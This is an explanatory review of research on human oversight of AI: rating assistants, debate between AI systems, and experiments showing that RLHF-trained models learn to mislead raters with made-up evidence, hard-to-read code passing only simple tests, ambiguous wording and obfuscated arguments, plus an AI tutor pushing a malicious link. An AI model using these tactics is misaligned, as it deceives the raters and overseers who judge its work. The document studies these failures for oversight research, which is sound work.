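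Evidence may affect people's reliance on AI differently than explanations do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the AI system's explanations more reported relying on the system more, while those who used the underlying evidence more reported relying on it less. This is only a correlation, and people who already distrusted the system may have been more likely to look at the evidence.

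### AI-written critiques

Early work on rating assistants tested AI systems that write critiques. According to Glaese and colleagues, Saunders and colleagues (2022) found that model-written critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese and colleagues, 2024) tested CriticGPT, a model that looks for errors in computer code. Jain and colleagues report that CriticGPT did better than individual people, but that people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

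McAleese's group described a trade-off between how comprehensive a critic is and how often it invents problems. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 answers are flawed. A thorough critic might object to 45 of them and to 190 of the 950 sound answers, so only 19 per cent of its objections would be right. A cautious critic might object to 30 flawed answers and 19 sound ones, so 61 per cent of its objections would be right. The thorough critic finds more flaws, but a rater who has dismissed several false objections in a row may read the next one less carefully.

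A critique combines several kinds of help, including a verdict, the reasoning behind it and perhaps some evidence. Jain and colleagues later separated these parts to see which ones help raters.

### Dividing the work between people and an AI system

They first tested whether people and an AI system could do better by dividing the work. They trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to fact-check a sentence in five steps: split it into claims, search the web, select word-for-word quotations, explain whether the quotations support each claim, and give a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each of the 1,918 sentences, discarded badly formatted outputs, and took the most common verdict. They used the share of the remaining runs that gave this verdict as the system's confidence.

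The AI fact-checker matched the gold label 87.7 per cent of the time, well above the 80.6 per cent for the raters' majority verdicts. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62 per cent or lower, it was right only 60.5 per cent of the time, and the majority verdicts were right 71.3 per cent of the time. If developers use the raters' verdicts on a share $q$ of the items and the AI system's on the rest, their gain over using the AI system alone is

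$$\text{gain} = q\,(A_{\text{people}} - A_{\text{AI}})$$

where both accuracies refer to the items that people judge. Here $q$ is 280 out of 1,918, or 14.6 per cent, and people have an advantage of 10.8 points, so the gain is 1.6 points. The combined accuracy was 89.3 per cent, significantly better than the AI system alone. Jain and colleagues chose the 62 per cent cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so it may be smaller on new ones.

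This arrangement also limits how much people can improve accuracy. The AI fact-checker made about 236 mistakes, and about 111 of them were among the 280 sentences that went to people. Nobody reviewed the other 125, which the AI had made with higher confidence, so even perfect raters would have raised the combined accuracy to only about 93.5 per cent.

### Which kind of help works

Jain and colleagues then gave raters parts of the AI fact-checker's output while they judged. They compared nine forms of help with no help, with about 72 raters in each of the ten groups. Some raters saw only the search results, some also saw the selected quotations, and others saw various combinations of the reasoning, the verdict and the confidence score. One group saw two outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. These are the results for three of the groups on the 280 low-confidence sentences.

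| Help that raters received | Fact-checker right | Fact-checker wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The paper does not state the 45 per cent figure in its text, but the other numbers in that row imply it.)

Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdict were helped most when the AI fact-checker was right and hurt most when it was wrong. Raters who saw only the search results and quotations did significantly better when it was right and no worse when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that the quotations may contain useful information even when the fact-checker draws the wrong conclusion. For example, it might find the correct date of a treaty but misread the sentence it is checking.

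Of the nine forms of help tested, only showing search results and quotations made raters significantly more accurate overall than unaided raters (p = 0.023). Even if none of the nine worked, there would be roughly a one-in-five chance of at least one result this strong. Search results and quotations were also not significantly better than most of the other forms. Among raters who could earn a bonus, a separate group given the same help scored 72.4 per cent, against 68.9 per cent for unaided raters, but this difference was not significant.

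The best form of help probably depends on how often the assistant is right. If the effects in the table were the same everywhere, raters would be more accurate with the verdict and reasoning than with evidence alone once the assistant was right more than about 74 per cent of the time. A developer who looked only at accuracy would then choose the form of help that makes people worst at catching the assistant's mistakes. This matters most when the assistant and the agent may miss the same errors, as they may have here, because a Gemini model was checking sentences written by Gemini.

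Warnings and a bonus did little to prevent over-reliance on the AI. Raters with AI help learned at the start that the assistant could make mistakes, and its box on the screen carried another warning. In the bonus experiment, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80 per cent of their ratings right. On sentences the AI fact-checker got wrong, unaided raters did somewhat better with the bonus, but raters who saw its reasoning and verdict still did much worse than unaided raters with the same bonus.

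The group that saw arguments for both verdicts did not over-rely on either, but got no benefit when the AI fact-checker was right. Their accuracy was 64.9 per cent, slightly but not significantly below that of unaided raters. Jain and colleagues had not trained the model to argue both sides, and these raters had twice as much text to read as any other group, and many of them may therefore have ignored it. Raters took longer with every form of help than without any, and longest when they saw only search results.

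### What happened when raters had practised

Jain and colleagues next collected enough ratings to combine raters' votes. They gave 264 people the search results and quotations, then used the majority verdict on each low-confidence sentence and the AI fact-checker's verdict on the rest. This combination was right 91.3 per cent of the time, compared with 89.3 per cent with unaided raters and 87.7 per cent for the AI fact-checker alone.

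But the 89.3 per cent came from the first experiment, and the new one was open to people who had already taken part, so some of the two-point improvement may have come from practice. In a third wave of experiments, with the same pool of raters, unaided individuals were right 82.7 per cent of the time over all the sentences, up from 75.1 per cent in the first wave. On the 280 low-confidence sentences, they were right 74.1 per cent of the time, compared with 75.1 per cent for the individual raters behind the 91.3 per cent figure, who had help.

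With practised raters, quotations and search results no longer made a significant difference. Combined accuracy was 90.5 per cent with them and 90.3 per cent without. The fullest help, which showed everything including the verdict and the confidence score, now significantly lowered accuracy on the low-confidence sentences, from 74.1 per cent for unaided raters to 70.0 per cent. Leaving out the confidence score removed the significant harm but did not make the help useful.

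Experienced raters may have learned to find the same evidence themselves, since everyone could search the web. The pool may also have improved because better raters were more likely to come back, and some had done fact-checking for other teams at Google in the meantime. A developer who tests a rating assistant only on newcomers may therefore choose one that slows down or misleads experienced raters. Jain and colleagues conclude that developers need to keep adapting the help as raters improve. They also suggest building assistants that teach raters. If such an assistant later became less useful, that might be a sign that the teaching had worked.

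### A wider test

Raters do more than fact-check single sentences. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested the same idea on 1,886 items from nine sources. The items included graduate-level science, questions about long stories, puzzles and factual questions that need a web search. Three sources contained transcripts of AI assistants, some of which were deceiving the user or carrying out a hidden task, and participants judged whether the assistant's behaviour was suspicious.

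The AI system was GPT-5-mini, and 420 people on Prolific answered without its help. The researchers left one set of factual questions out of the combination because GPT-5-mini got 98.3 per cent of them right. They used 40 per cent of the remaining items to set the rules for choosing between the AI system's answer and the people's, and tested those rules on the other 952. GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9 per cent of the test items and the majority of people on 49.9 per cent. The best combination scored 69.3 per cent, 0.4 points more than GPT-5-mini alone, or about four items. Xu and colleagues calculate that a study of this size had only about a 5 per cent chance of detecting a difference that small. They had planned for the larger effect that Jain found.

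People were right where GPT-5-mini was wrong on only 8.9 per cent of the items, so a perfect rule for choosing between them would have reached about 78 per cent accuracy. The rules fell far short of this because they relied on confidence, and GPT-5-mini was often as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On the three sets of deception transcripts, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. In one set, it was wrong about 40 per cent of the time, usually with high confidence. A rule based on confidence will therefore tend not to send people the deceptive transcripts that the AI system misses.

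Xu and colleagues also tried two kinds of help on items where GPT-5-mini's confidence was lowest. In one, people saw its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. In the other, GPT-5-mini broke the question into parts, answered each part, sent the parts where its confidence was low to a person, and put together a final answer. The table gives individual participants' accuracy on the 122 of these items in the test set.

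| Help | GPT-5-mini right (46 items) | GPT-5-mini wrong (76 items) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Two suggested answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Question broken into parts | 35.8% | 20.5% |

The two suggestions raised accuracy over all these items from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, but most of the gain came when GPT-5-mini was right. The 5-point gain when it was wrong could have been due to chance. Participants followed its suggestions 77 per cent of the time when it was right and 61 per cent of the time when it was wrong. Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, but it does not meet Jain's definition because participants did no worse on those items than people without help. This may be because GPT-5-mini's second suggestion was sometimes correct, or because people who followed a wrong suggestion would have been wrong anyway.

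Xu and colleagues read the individual items and found that suggestions helped most when they were easy to check. For instance, people given a suggested answer to a question about a long story knew what to look for in the text. On tedious puzzles, people given a wrong suggestion seemed tempted to skip work they could have done correctly. People also tended to fix on the first suggestion even when the second was right.

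Breaking questions into parts helped when they required several separate searches, but failed on all 17 deception transcripts in this test. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get the user to click on a malicious link. GPT-5-mini divided the conversation into ten gardening questions, covering weeds, ground cover and how to keep cats away. None was about whether the tutor's behaviour was suspicious, so the people answering them had no chance to report it.

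### Why the two studies differ

The formula for the gain accounts for much of the difference. In the first study, on items where the AI system's confidence was low, people were right 71.3 per cent of the time and the system 60.5 per cent. In the second, people's majority answer was right on 35.2 per cent of such items and GPT-5-mini on 37.7 per cent, so sending all of them to people would have lowered the combined accuracy. Jain and colleagues had also trained their AI system for one task, and its confidence matched its accuracy fairly well on that task. Xu and colleagues used a general model on many kinds of question, and measured their gain on items they had not used to set the rules.

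The help also differed, since Xu and colleagues showed people proposed answers, while the most successful help in the first study showed evidence and no answer. Nobody in the second study received evidence alone, so it does not contradict the finding about evidence. Two features of the second study may also have blurred its comparisons. Participants could consult AI tools as long as they did not rely on them entirely, so some answers counted as given without help may have come from chatbots. In the graduate-level science questions, the correct answer was always the first option, which would have favoured anyone inclined to pick it.

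The studies are also not fully independent. Rishub Jain shared first authorship of the 2025 study and led the 2026 one, and both studies recruited participants through Prolific. The 2026 result was less favourable than the 2025 one, so it is unlikely to reflect a wish to confirm the earlier finding. But anything unusual about Prolific's workers would affect both studies. Neither study tested experts, who might correct far more of an AI system's mistakes on graduate-level science.

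### When combinations beat either side alone

Complementarity is when people and an AI system together do better than either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) studied it in a meta-analysis, statistically combining the results of many earlier experiments. As Jain and colleagues summarise it, combinations often did worse than one side working alone. They were more likely to succeed when people were better than the AI system at the task, and when the AI system did only part of the task.

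Jain's results fit both conditions. Combining verdicts helped because people were better than the AI fact-checker on the sentences they received, and the most useful assistance left the verdict to the rater. Xu's results qualify the second condition, since dividing up a task helps only if the parts still contain the question the rater is supposed to answer. Xu and colleagues also suggest dividing work by type of question. In one set of deception transcripts, people caught assistants that manipulated users socially, for example to obtain a researcher's email address, while GPT-5-mini caught technical threats such as suspicious links. The researchers noticed this pattern only after seeing the results, and in few transcripts, so it needs testing on new ones.

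Another approach is to change how people think about the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, studied cognitive forcing functions, which are interface features that make people reason for themselves, such as requiring a decision before the advice appears. Jain and colleagues cite this work as evidence that such features can reduce over-reliance, and argue that showing evidence without a verdict has a similar effect because the rater has no conclusion to copy.

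Recchia's participants made an initial decision and still deferred to GPT-4, so this step does not always prevent overreliance. Jain and colleagues report that a 2025 experiment by He and colleagues found that taking people through an AI system's work step by step can reduce blind trust but may also make them reject good advice. Someone who has just committed to a verdict may defend it even when the assistant is right.

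Developers could record a rater's initial judgement of an answer, made with the evidence in front of her, and have her judge it again after seeing the AI assistant's verdict. On questions with gold labels, comparing the two judgements would show how often she corrected a mistake and how often she changed a correct judgement to a wrong one. If she did the second more often, the developers could use her initial judgement and stop showing her the assistant's verdict.

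## Having two AI systems argue opposite sides before a rater

When a rating assistant gives a wrong verdict, the rater usually hears no argument against it. Debate provides one by having two AI systems argue for different answers to a question. The rater, called the judge in debate studies, decides which system is right. Irving and two colleagues proposed the method in 2018, and researchers have since run experiments on whether it helps human raters.

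### The procedure and the hypothesis

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* gives the example of someone who asks where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first objects that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks, and the first has no answer. The rater picks Bali. Developers train both debaters to win, which rewards each for pointing out what the other got wrong or left out.

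The debaters could have argued about the heat or the cost of the flight instead, but a skilled debater raises the objection most likely to win. If the passport was the best objection to Bali and it failed, the rater can infer from a short debate that the objections she never read would probably have failed too.

The hypothesis behind debate is that when both sides argue as well as possible, the argument people find most convincing will lead to a true and useful answer. This requires lying to be harder than refuting a lie. The rater does not have to find the flaw in a false answer, only recognise it when the opponent points it out.

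A test with clumsy liars provides little evidence about this hypothesis. In the informal games with a hidden picture of a cat or dog, the honest debater usually won. But the rater could have exposed the liar by asking both debaters to name as many details of the picture as they could in 15 seconds, which might not work on an AI system.

### Good raters and weak raters

Irving and Askell conjecture that debate amplifies the ability a rater already has. A good rater can follow arguments she would never have thought of and set aside a bias once somebody points it out. A weak rater may accept arguments that fit her bias and reject any explanation of why her evidence is misleading. The debater who exploits the bias then wins, and training produces more arguments of that kind.

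A simple model shows how this could create a threshold. Suppose a debate covers five separate points, the rater sides with the honest debater on each with probability $p$, and she picks whoever wins the most points. She picks the honest debater 68 per cent of the time if $p$ is 60 per cent, and 32 per cent of the time if $p$ is 40 per cent. With 25 points, the figures are 85 and 15 per cent. Adding points therefore makes her more accurate if $p$ is above 50 per cent and less accurate if it is below.

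Irving and Askell call the threshold only an intuition. Debate may neither help nor hurt much across a wide range of middling rater ability, and the threshold may vary so much between questions that even strong raters fall below it on many of them. Irving and Askell did not know whether most people are above or below it.

Their own attempt at an expert debate went badly. Two people who knew theoretical computer science argued about whether the problem classes P and BPP are probably equal. The question is roughly whether a computer that can make random choices can quickly solve problems that an ordinary one can't. One debater was lying, and each could quote a snippet of a definition from Wikipedia. To keep the liar's manner from revealing who was lying, the debaters wrote a transcript with little input from the layperson in the room and then showed it to several others.

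Even the layperson in the room picked the liar, having misunderstood the question. The honest debater could easily have corrected the mistake but didn't know the layperson had made it. In a later debate, about quantum computers, the layperson could ask questions throughout. Everyone who judged it identified the honest debater, including people who saw only the finished transcript. The questions may have made the difference, but this was one debate on a different subject.

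### Debates about a story

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, used the same kind of story questions as Bowman and colleagues. Experienced writers read each story and argued for either the right answer or a wrong one, supporting their case with quotations. They earned a bonus for convincing a rater, which was five times as large if the answer was wrong. Then 194 people recruited online had 90 seconds to look at the story and choose between the two answers.

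On about half the questions, raters were right 68.0 per cent of the time when they saw only the story, 73.3 per cent when they also saw the quotations, and 71.7 per cent when they saw the story, quotations and arguments. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the other questions. Of the 91 people who answered a survey afterwards, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, some after finding them misleading.

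The two arguments in each pair did not respond to each other, so the researchers next added a round in which writers attacked the opposing argument. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) kept the better-performing half of 32 raters and gave them up to five minutes for each judgement. The arguments and counter-arguments still made no significant difference.

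Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, hid the story from the rater. Nineteen people, most of them from New York University's debating team, took turns as debaters and raters. The debaters could read the story and show the rater short passages, which the screen marked as genuine. The rater read their opening statements, asked questions, and chose when to end the debate. For comparison, some raters talked to a single expert who argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. Debate researchers call this consultancy.

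Raters were right in 84 per cent of debates and 74 per cent of consultancies. Debates were also shorter, at 2.7 rounds on average compared with 4.0. To reward honest probabilities as well as correct choices, the researchers scored each rater by

$$S = \log_2(p) - 0.05\,t$$

where $p$ is the probability that she finally gave to the correct answer and $t$ is the number of times she chose to continue. Anyone who said 50 per cent at the start and stopped would score −1. Raters averaged −0.89 after debates and −1.24 after consultancies, so those who questioned a single expert would have done better, by this measure, to give up at once. They were sometimes confident in the wrong answer, and the formula penalises that heavily.

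Michael and colleagues also read through the cases in which raters chose wrongly. Each format produced only about 25, so the percentages represent small numbers of cases. In 46 per cent of the failed debates, the honest debater had not used important evidence, and in 38 per cent the rater had overlooked a clear argument. In a third, the rater had stopped too early, either after a single round or just after changing her mind, before the other side could reply. Developers could prevent this by requiring one more round. The most common problem in the failed consultancies, at 52 per cent, was that the rater never got the key evidence out of a dishonest expert.

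The comparison was not fully random, since the researchers introduced consultancy months after the debates began and the group of participants had changed by then. Two raters judged 36 debates between them without a mistake. They may be what Irving and Askell call "superjudges", but luck could also explain their records. If each judged 18 debates, a rater who is right 84 per cent of the time would have a 4 per cent chance of a perfect record, so among this many people, one or two could have one by chance.

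In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), from University College London, Anthropic and other organisations, replaced the human debaters with AI systems. They used GPT-4 Turbo to write 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that another model predicted would be most persuasive. Debates had three rounds, and transcripts in any format could have at most 900 words. The researchers chose 21 raters from 30 recruits by how well they agreed with one another and explained their decisions, without checking their answers against the correct ones. Raters were right 60 per cent of the time unaided, 78 per cent with consultancy and 88 per cent with debate.

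| Experiment | Debaters | Rater's access to the story | Debate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish, one round | people | 90 seconds | 71.7% | 73.3% (quotations only) |
| Parrish, two rounds | people | up to 5 minutes | 72.2% | 74.8% (quotations only) |
| Michael | people | none | 84% | 74% (consultancy) |
| Michael | GPT-4 | none | 78% | 80% (consultancy) |
| Khan | GPT-4 Turbo | none | 88% | 78% (consultancy) |

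(The figure for Parrish's one-round debates covers about half the questions.)

### What the debaters know that the rater does not

In the experiments where debate failed, the rater could look at the story herself. The quotations helped her find the right passage, and after that the arguments helped little. When the story was hidden, she could learn about it only from the experts, but she could trust the marked quotations whichever expert supplied them.

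Much of the gain in Khan's experiment therefore came from information rather than opposition. One expert who supplied genuine quotations, and was wrong half the time, raised raters' accuracy by 18 points. Adding an opponent and dropping the rater's questions raised it by another 10. Jain's raters, who could search the web, gained nothing from seeing arguments for both verdicts. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work and reports that, when AI models were the raters and nothing was hidden from them, debate did not consistently beat simply asking the model for its answer.

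Hidden information cannot be the whole explanation, because debate made no difference when Michael's debaters were GPT-4. GPT-4 was unconvincing when it argued for the wrong answer. Raters who questioned it alone were right 87 per cent of the time in those cases, compared with 74 per cent when it argued for the right answer. It also kept repeating quotations. With skilled human experts, accuracy rose in debates and fell in consultancies, so the advantage of debate seems to grow as the experts become more persuasive. Khan's group found the same pattern when AI models did the judging.

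The experiments also gave conflicting results on whether raters should ask questions. Irving and Askell blamed their failed debate on the layperson's silence. Khan's group tried debates in which raters could comment between rounds, and *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review, reports that this made little difference to human accuracy. Questions probably matter more when the rater might misunderstand the topic, which is more likely in a debate about P and BPP than in one about a character in a story.

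### Debate against what the rater already believes

Michael's raters had no strong opinions, because the stories were fiction they had never read. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used claims about COVID-19, a subject on which people do have strong opinions. From 650 candidates, they selected 34 Americans with mainstream views about the disease and 34 with sceptical views. Each rater judged whether the claims were true before and after a three-round debate or consultancy with GPT-4o, in which the AI systems could cite sources. Experts had checked the claims against scientific articles.

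| Raters | Debate: before | Debate: after | Consultancy: before | Consultancy: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points among both mainstream raters and sceptics. Its 15-point lead over consultancy among mainstream raters was significant, but its 4.7-point lead among sceptics was not (p = 0.2). Rahman and colleagues conclude that debate helped mainstream raters most, but their test of whether its advantage differed between the groups was inconclusive.

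The two groups started with almost the same accuracy, although the researchers had chosen them for their opposed beliefs. General distrust of official advice apparently did little to predict whether someone would be right about a specific claim, such as how well cloth masks work compared with surgical ones. The experiment is therefore a weaker test of whether debate can overcome false beliefs than its design suggests.

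A better test is whether debate corrected people who were confident and wrong. Among raters who began more than 70 per cent sure of a wrong answer, 33 per cent changed to the right one after a debate and 42 per cent after a consultancy, a difference that could be due to chance. Debate's advantage in this experiment came from confident raters who were already right, of whom 13 per cent abandoned the correct answer after a debate and 27 per cent after a consultancy. Gershman's account would predict that confident people are hard to move, whoever is arguing.

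Debate also kept confidence closer to accuracy. The Brier score, for which lower is better, was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies.

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues published a larger experiment in which the debaters, both copies of Claude Opus 4.5, had no hidden text. The debates covered ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, and about half the participants started with a false general belief about the development in their debate. For example, someone who thought that supersonic aircraft had never existed might judge a debate about whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market or only explored the idea. Each person judged only one debate, so that no debate could influence how they judged another. The experiment had five versions and 507 participants in total.

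Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after debate, a significant increase, and fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent after consultancy. But the debate group started below 50 per cent, so merely confusing its members into guessing would have raised their accuracy to about 50 per cent. Judging by the percentages, the debate group had 92 people and the consultancy group had 80. With groups this small, the final 57.6 per cent is not clearly better than guessing, and the final 9-point gap between the groups has a margin of error of about 15 points. An experiment in which both groups began equally wrong would be more convincing.

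Carro and colleagues also calculated what small groups would have decided by voting. When they weighted each vote by the person's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it. Although discussion had helped Navajas' live audience, letting people discuss the debate in groups did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0 per cent before the discussion and 62.2 per cent afterwards.

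### Wording and arguments that nobody can pin down

Debaters in all these experiments may have missed the best ways to cheat. Barnes and Christiano reported in 2020 that dishonest debaters in OpenAI's earlier experiments with human debaters could win by using ambiguous language or arguments whose flaws were hard to find. Both tactics undermine the assumption that a lie is easy to refute.

A debater can exploit ambiguous language by switching between two meanings of a word. For example, a debater might say that a heat pump "works" at −20 °C, implying that it keeps the house warm. If the opponent objects that the pump gives too little heat at that temperature, the debater can reply that "works" meant only that the machine keeps running. Once the argument has moved on, the debater can go back to implying that the house stays warm. The rater may not notice the change, and the opponent has to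 spend words on a definition.

Barnes and Christiano proposed cross-examination as a remedy. The opponent questions a copy of the debater saved earlier in the debate. The copy has to say what "works" means without knowing which meaning will be convenient later, and the rater can compare its answer with what the debater says now. Because developers can save a copy of an AI system but not of a person, AISI warns that experiments with human debaters can only approximate cross-examination. Michael's experiments did not use it.

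Obfuscated arguments are harder to deal with. Suppose a dishonest debater presents an argument with 100 plausible-looking steps, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. The opponent may be sure the conclusion is wrong but unable to show why. If the rater has time to check only one step, and the opponent has to guess which, the chance of finding the error is 1 per cent. The rater can't simply reject long arguments in which no one has found a mistake, because some are correct.

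Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a different format in 2025, called prover-estimator debate. One AI system, the prover, breaks the argument into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, says how probable each claim is. The estimator doesn't have to locate the error, because it can express a little doubt about every claim, which may add up to a lot of doubt about the conclusion. If a conclusion needs 100 independent claims to be true and each is 99 per cent likely, the conclusion is only about 37 per cent likely.

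But if each claim is 99.9 per cent likely, the conclusion is 90 per cent likely, so a tiny change in the estimates has reversed the verdict. AISI notes that methods of this kind depend on stability, meaning that small changes in the inputs should not produce very different results. Arguments that depend on a long chain of near-certain steps are not stable in this sense.

Nobody appears to have tested prover-estimator debate with people. In its agenda as of May 2026, AISI described the method as empirically untested and asked for experiments in which people play the AI systems' roles. One difficulty for such experiments is that people are unlikely to distinguish reliably between probabilities of 99 and 99.9 per cent, even if the argument depends on the difference.

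### Conversations in which nobody argues the other side

Most people who use a dialogue agent hear from that agent alone. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the rater in a consultancy. The experiments above therefore apply to ordinary conversations mainly through their consultancy condition, which debate outperformed.

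Raters did poorly when a single adviser argued for the wrong answer. In Rahman's experiment, raters who started out right ended with the right answer only 49 per cent of the time when the AI system argued for a false claim. In Michael's, human experts arguing for the wrong answer deceived raters 40 per cent of the time. Since raters were right in 74 per cent of consultancies overall, they must have been right about 88 per cent of the time when the expert was honest.

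Michael and colleagues intended consultancy as a worst case for RLHF. Unlike their consultants, a normal dialogue agent is not wrong half the time or told to deceive. Suppose an agent gives 90 good answers and 10 bad ones, and a rater accepts and rejects them at the same rates as Michael's raters did with human experts. She will accept 4 of the bad answers and reject about 11 of the good ones, for an accuracy of 85 per cent. Accepting every answer would be 90 per cent accurate. In practice, she would probably come to defer to the agent, as Recchia's participants did to GPT-4, and accept more of the bad answers.

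A result in favour of debate shows that raters can use a counter-argument when given one, but not that they could have thought of it themselves or that practice with debates would teach them to. Developers could still use debate when they collect ratings, in the hope that an agent trained on those ratings will avoid claims that an opponent could refute, even when it has no opponent. The debate experiments with human raters did not test this, because they measured the raters' judgements and not how an agent behaved afterwards.

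Debate also needs a question and at least two candidate answers, and many conversations have neither. In a debate about whether the man who wanted to remove his wall could do so safely, an opponent would have had a strong incentive to mention that some walls parallel to the joists support a beam. But he asked only how to tell whether it was safe and then how to demolish it. Michael and colleagues note that when a real user's question is ambiguous or mistaken, the debaters would have to find out what the user needs before committing to an answer. They warn that a debater could use that stage to talk the user into a version of the question whose answer is against the user's interests.

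## Testing raters after the agent has been trained on their approval

Most of the experiments described so far tested raters on answers from agents that had never learned from those raters. But developers collect ratings to train an agent, and training changes the answers raters see next. A rater who catches most of the agent's mistakes before training may miss most of them afterwards, even if her judgement has not worsened.

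Suppose an agent answers 60 per cent of questions correctly, and raters approve 90 per cent of its correct answers and 30 per cent of its wrong ones. The developer then trains the agent on their approval. The only effect is that its wrong answers become more convincing, so raters now approve 85 per cent of them.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are correct | 60% | 60% |
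| Correct answers approved | 90% | 90% |
| Wrong answers approved | 30% | 85% |
| All answers approved | 66% | 88% |
| Raters' accuracy | 82% | 60% |

The raters' sensitivity, $d'$, has fallen from about 1.8 to 0.2, so they can barely tell correct answers from wrong ones. A developer who looks only at approval will instead think that the agent has improved a great deal. If she assumes that raters still approve 90 per cent of correct answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones, she will calculate that 97 per cent of the answers are now correct.

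This can happen even if the agent learns no new way to mislead raters. Suppose one in seven wrong answers contains a made-up but believable statistic, and raters approve 90 per cent of these and 20 per cent of the other wrong answers. Their average approval of wrong answers is then 30 per cent, as in the table. Training makes approved answers more common, so the share of wrong answers with a made-up statistic could grow from 14 to 93 per cent, raising the average to 85 per cent. The raters always had this weakness, but the first test contained too few such answers to expose it.

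Raters also approve 90 per cent of correct answers in this example, so the agent could get just as much approval by answering correctly. Training is most likely to favour convincing errors on questions that the agent cannot answer correctly.

### An experiment with human raters

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how training an agent on human approval affected people's ability to judge its answers. They used two tasks with known answers. In one, the agent chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice, and raters had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the story in front of them. In the other, the agent wrote a program to solve a puzzle, and raters had ten minutes to decide whether the program worked and could run it on their own examples.

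The agents were small language models with 7 billion parameters. For the story questions, Wen and colleagues trained the agent against two reward models in separate runs. One was trained on people's judgements of answers to such questions, and the other on the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' replies. For the programs, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded the agent whenever its program passed the two simplest tests for the puzzle. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests.

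They recruited 35 freelancers for the story questions and 10 students with programming experience for the programs, after dropping applicants who did badly in a trial. For each task, the raters judged the agent's answers to 250 questions, from before and after training. They didn't know which version had written an answer, and none of them saw the same question twice.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval (points) | Raters' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
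|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of similar answers | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The agent's correctness barely rose in any of the three runs. The last column covers only questions that the agent got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the rise in that column. In the first run, raters ended up with an error rate above 50 per cent, which is worse than chance.

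The raters' error rate in that run rose much more than their approval rate, which suggests that the trained agent's arguments led them to reject more correct answers as well as accept more wrong ones. If the agent was right about half the time before and after training, approval of its correct answers must have fallen by about 10 points.

The error rate rose for 71, 76 and 90 per cent of the raters in the three runs, so a few gullible raters could not have produced these results. The raters had not become lazier either, since on the programs they spent slightly longer on the trained agent's work (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

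Wen and colleagues found that before training, the agent made up evidence that was often irrelevant, and its arguments sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, its arguments were consistent and the made-up evidence looked authoritative. Its programs became harder to read, so raters relied more on their own tests, which the faulty programs now tended to pass. One faulty program passed all three of a rater's tests but only 32.6 per cent of the puzzle's full set of tests. The untrained agent's program for the same puzzle passed 58.1 per cent, but its clearer layout let the rater see the mistake without running it.

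The researchers also trained agents directly on the gold labels. These agents gave more correct answers, and raters' approval of their wrong answers rose far less. The imperfect reward therefore caused most of the damage.

An automatic check did not help. Other researchers had deliberately trained a model to write sabotaged code, and had detected the sabotage almost perfectly from the model's internal activity. When Wen and colleagues adapted the method to their own agent, it did little better than guessing. Tests with planted errors can give a misleading picture of how well such tools, or human raters, work.

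### Objections to the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code behind Wen and colleagues' result and concluded that the training was far from ordinary, though Wen and colleagues had presented it as such. The program that trained the agent cut each story to 482 tokens (words or pieces of words), although the stories averaged about 5,000. GPT-4o judged that in 86 to 88 per cent of the examples the shortened text did not contain enough to answer the question. The reward models were never given the stories. So the agent usually lacked the information to answer correctly, and its reward did not depend on the story. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the agent learned to choose the same option, either A or B, about 98 per cent of the time.

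They then repeated the run that used general preferences, this time using a newer model (Llama 3.1), giving both the agent and the reward model the full stories, and prompting the agent to reason before answering. Correctness rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50 per cent in the original run.

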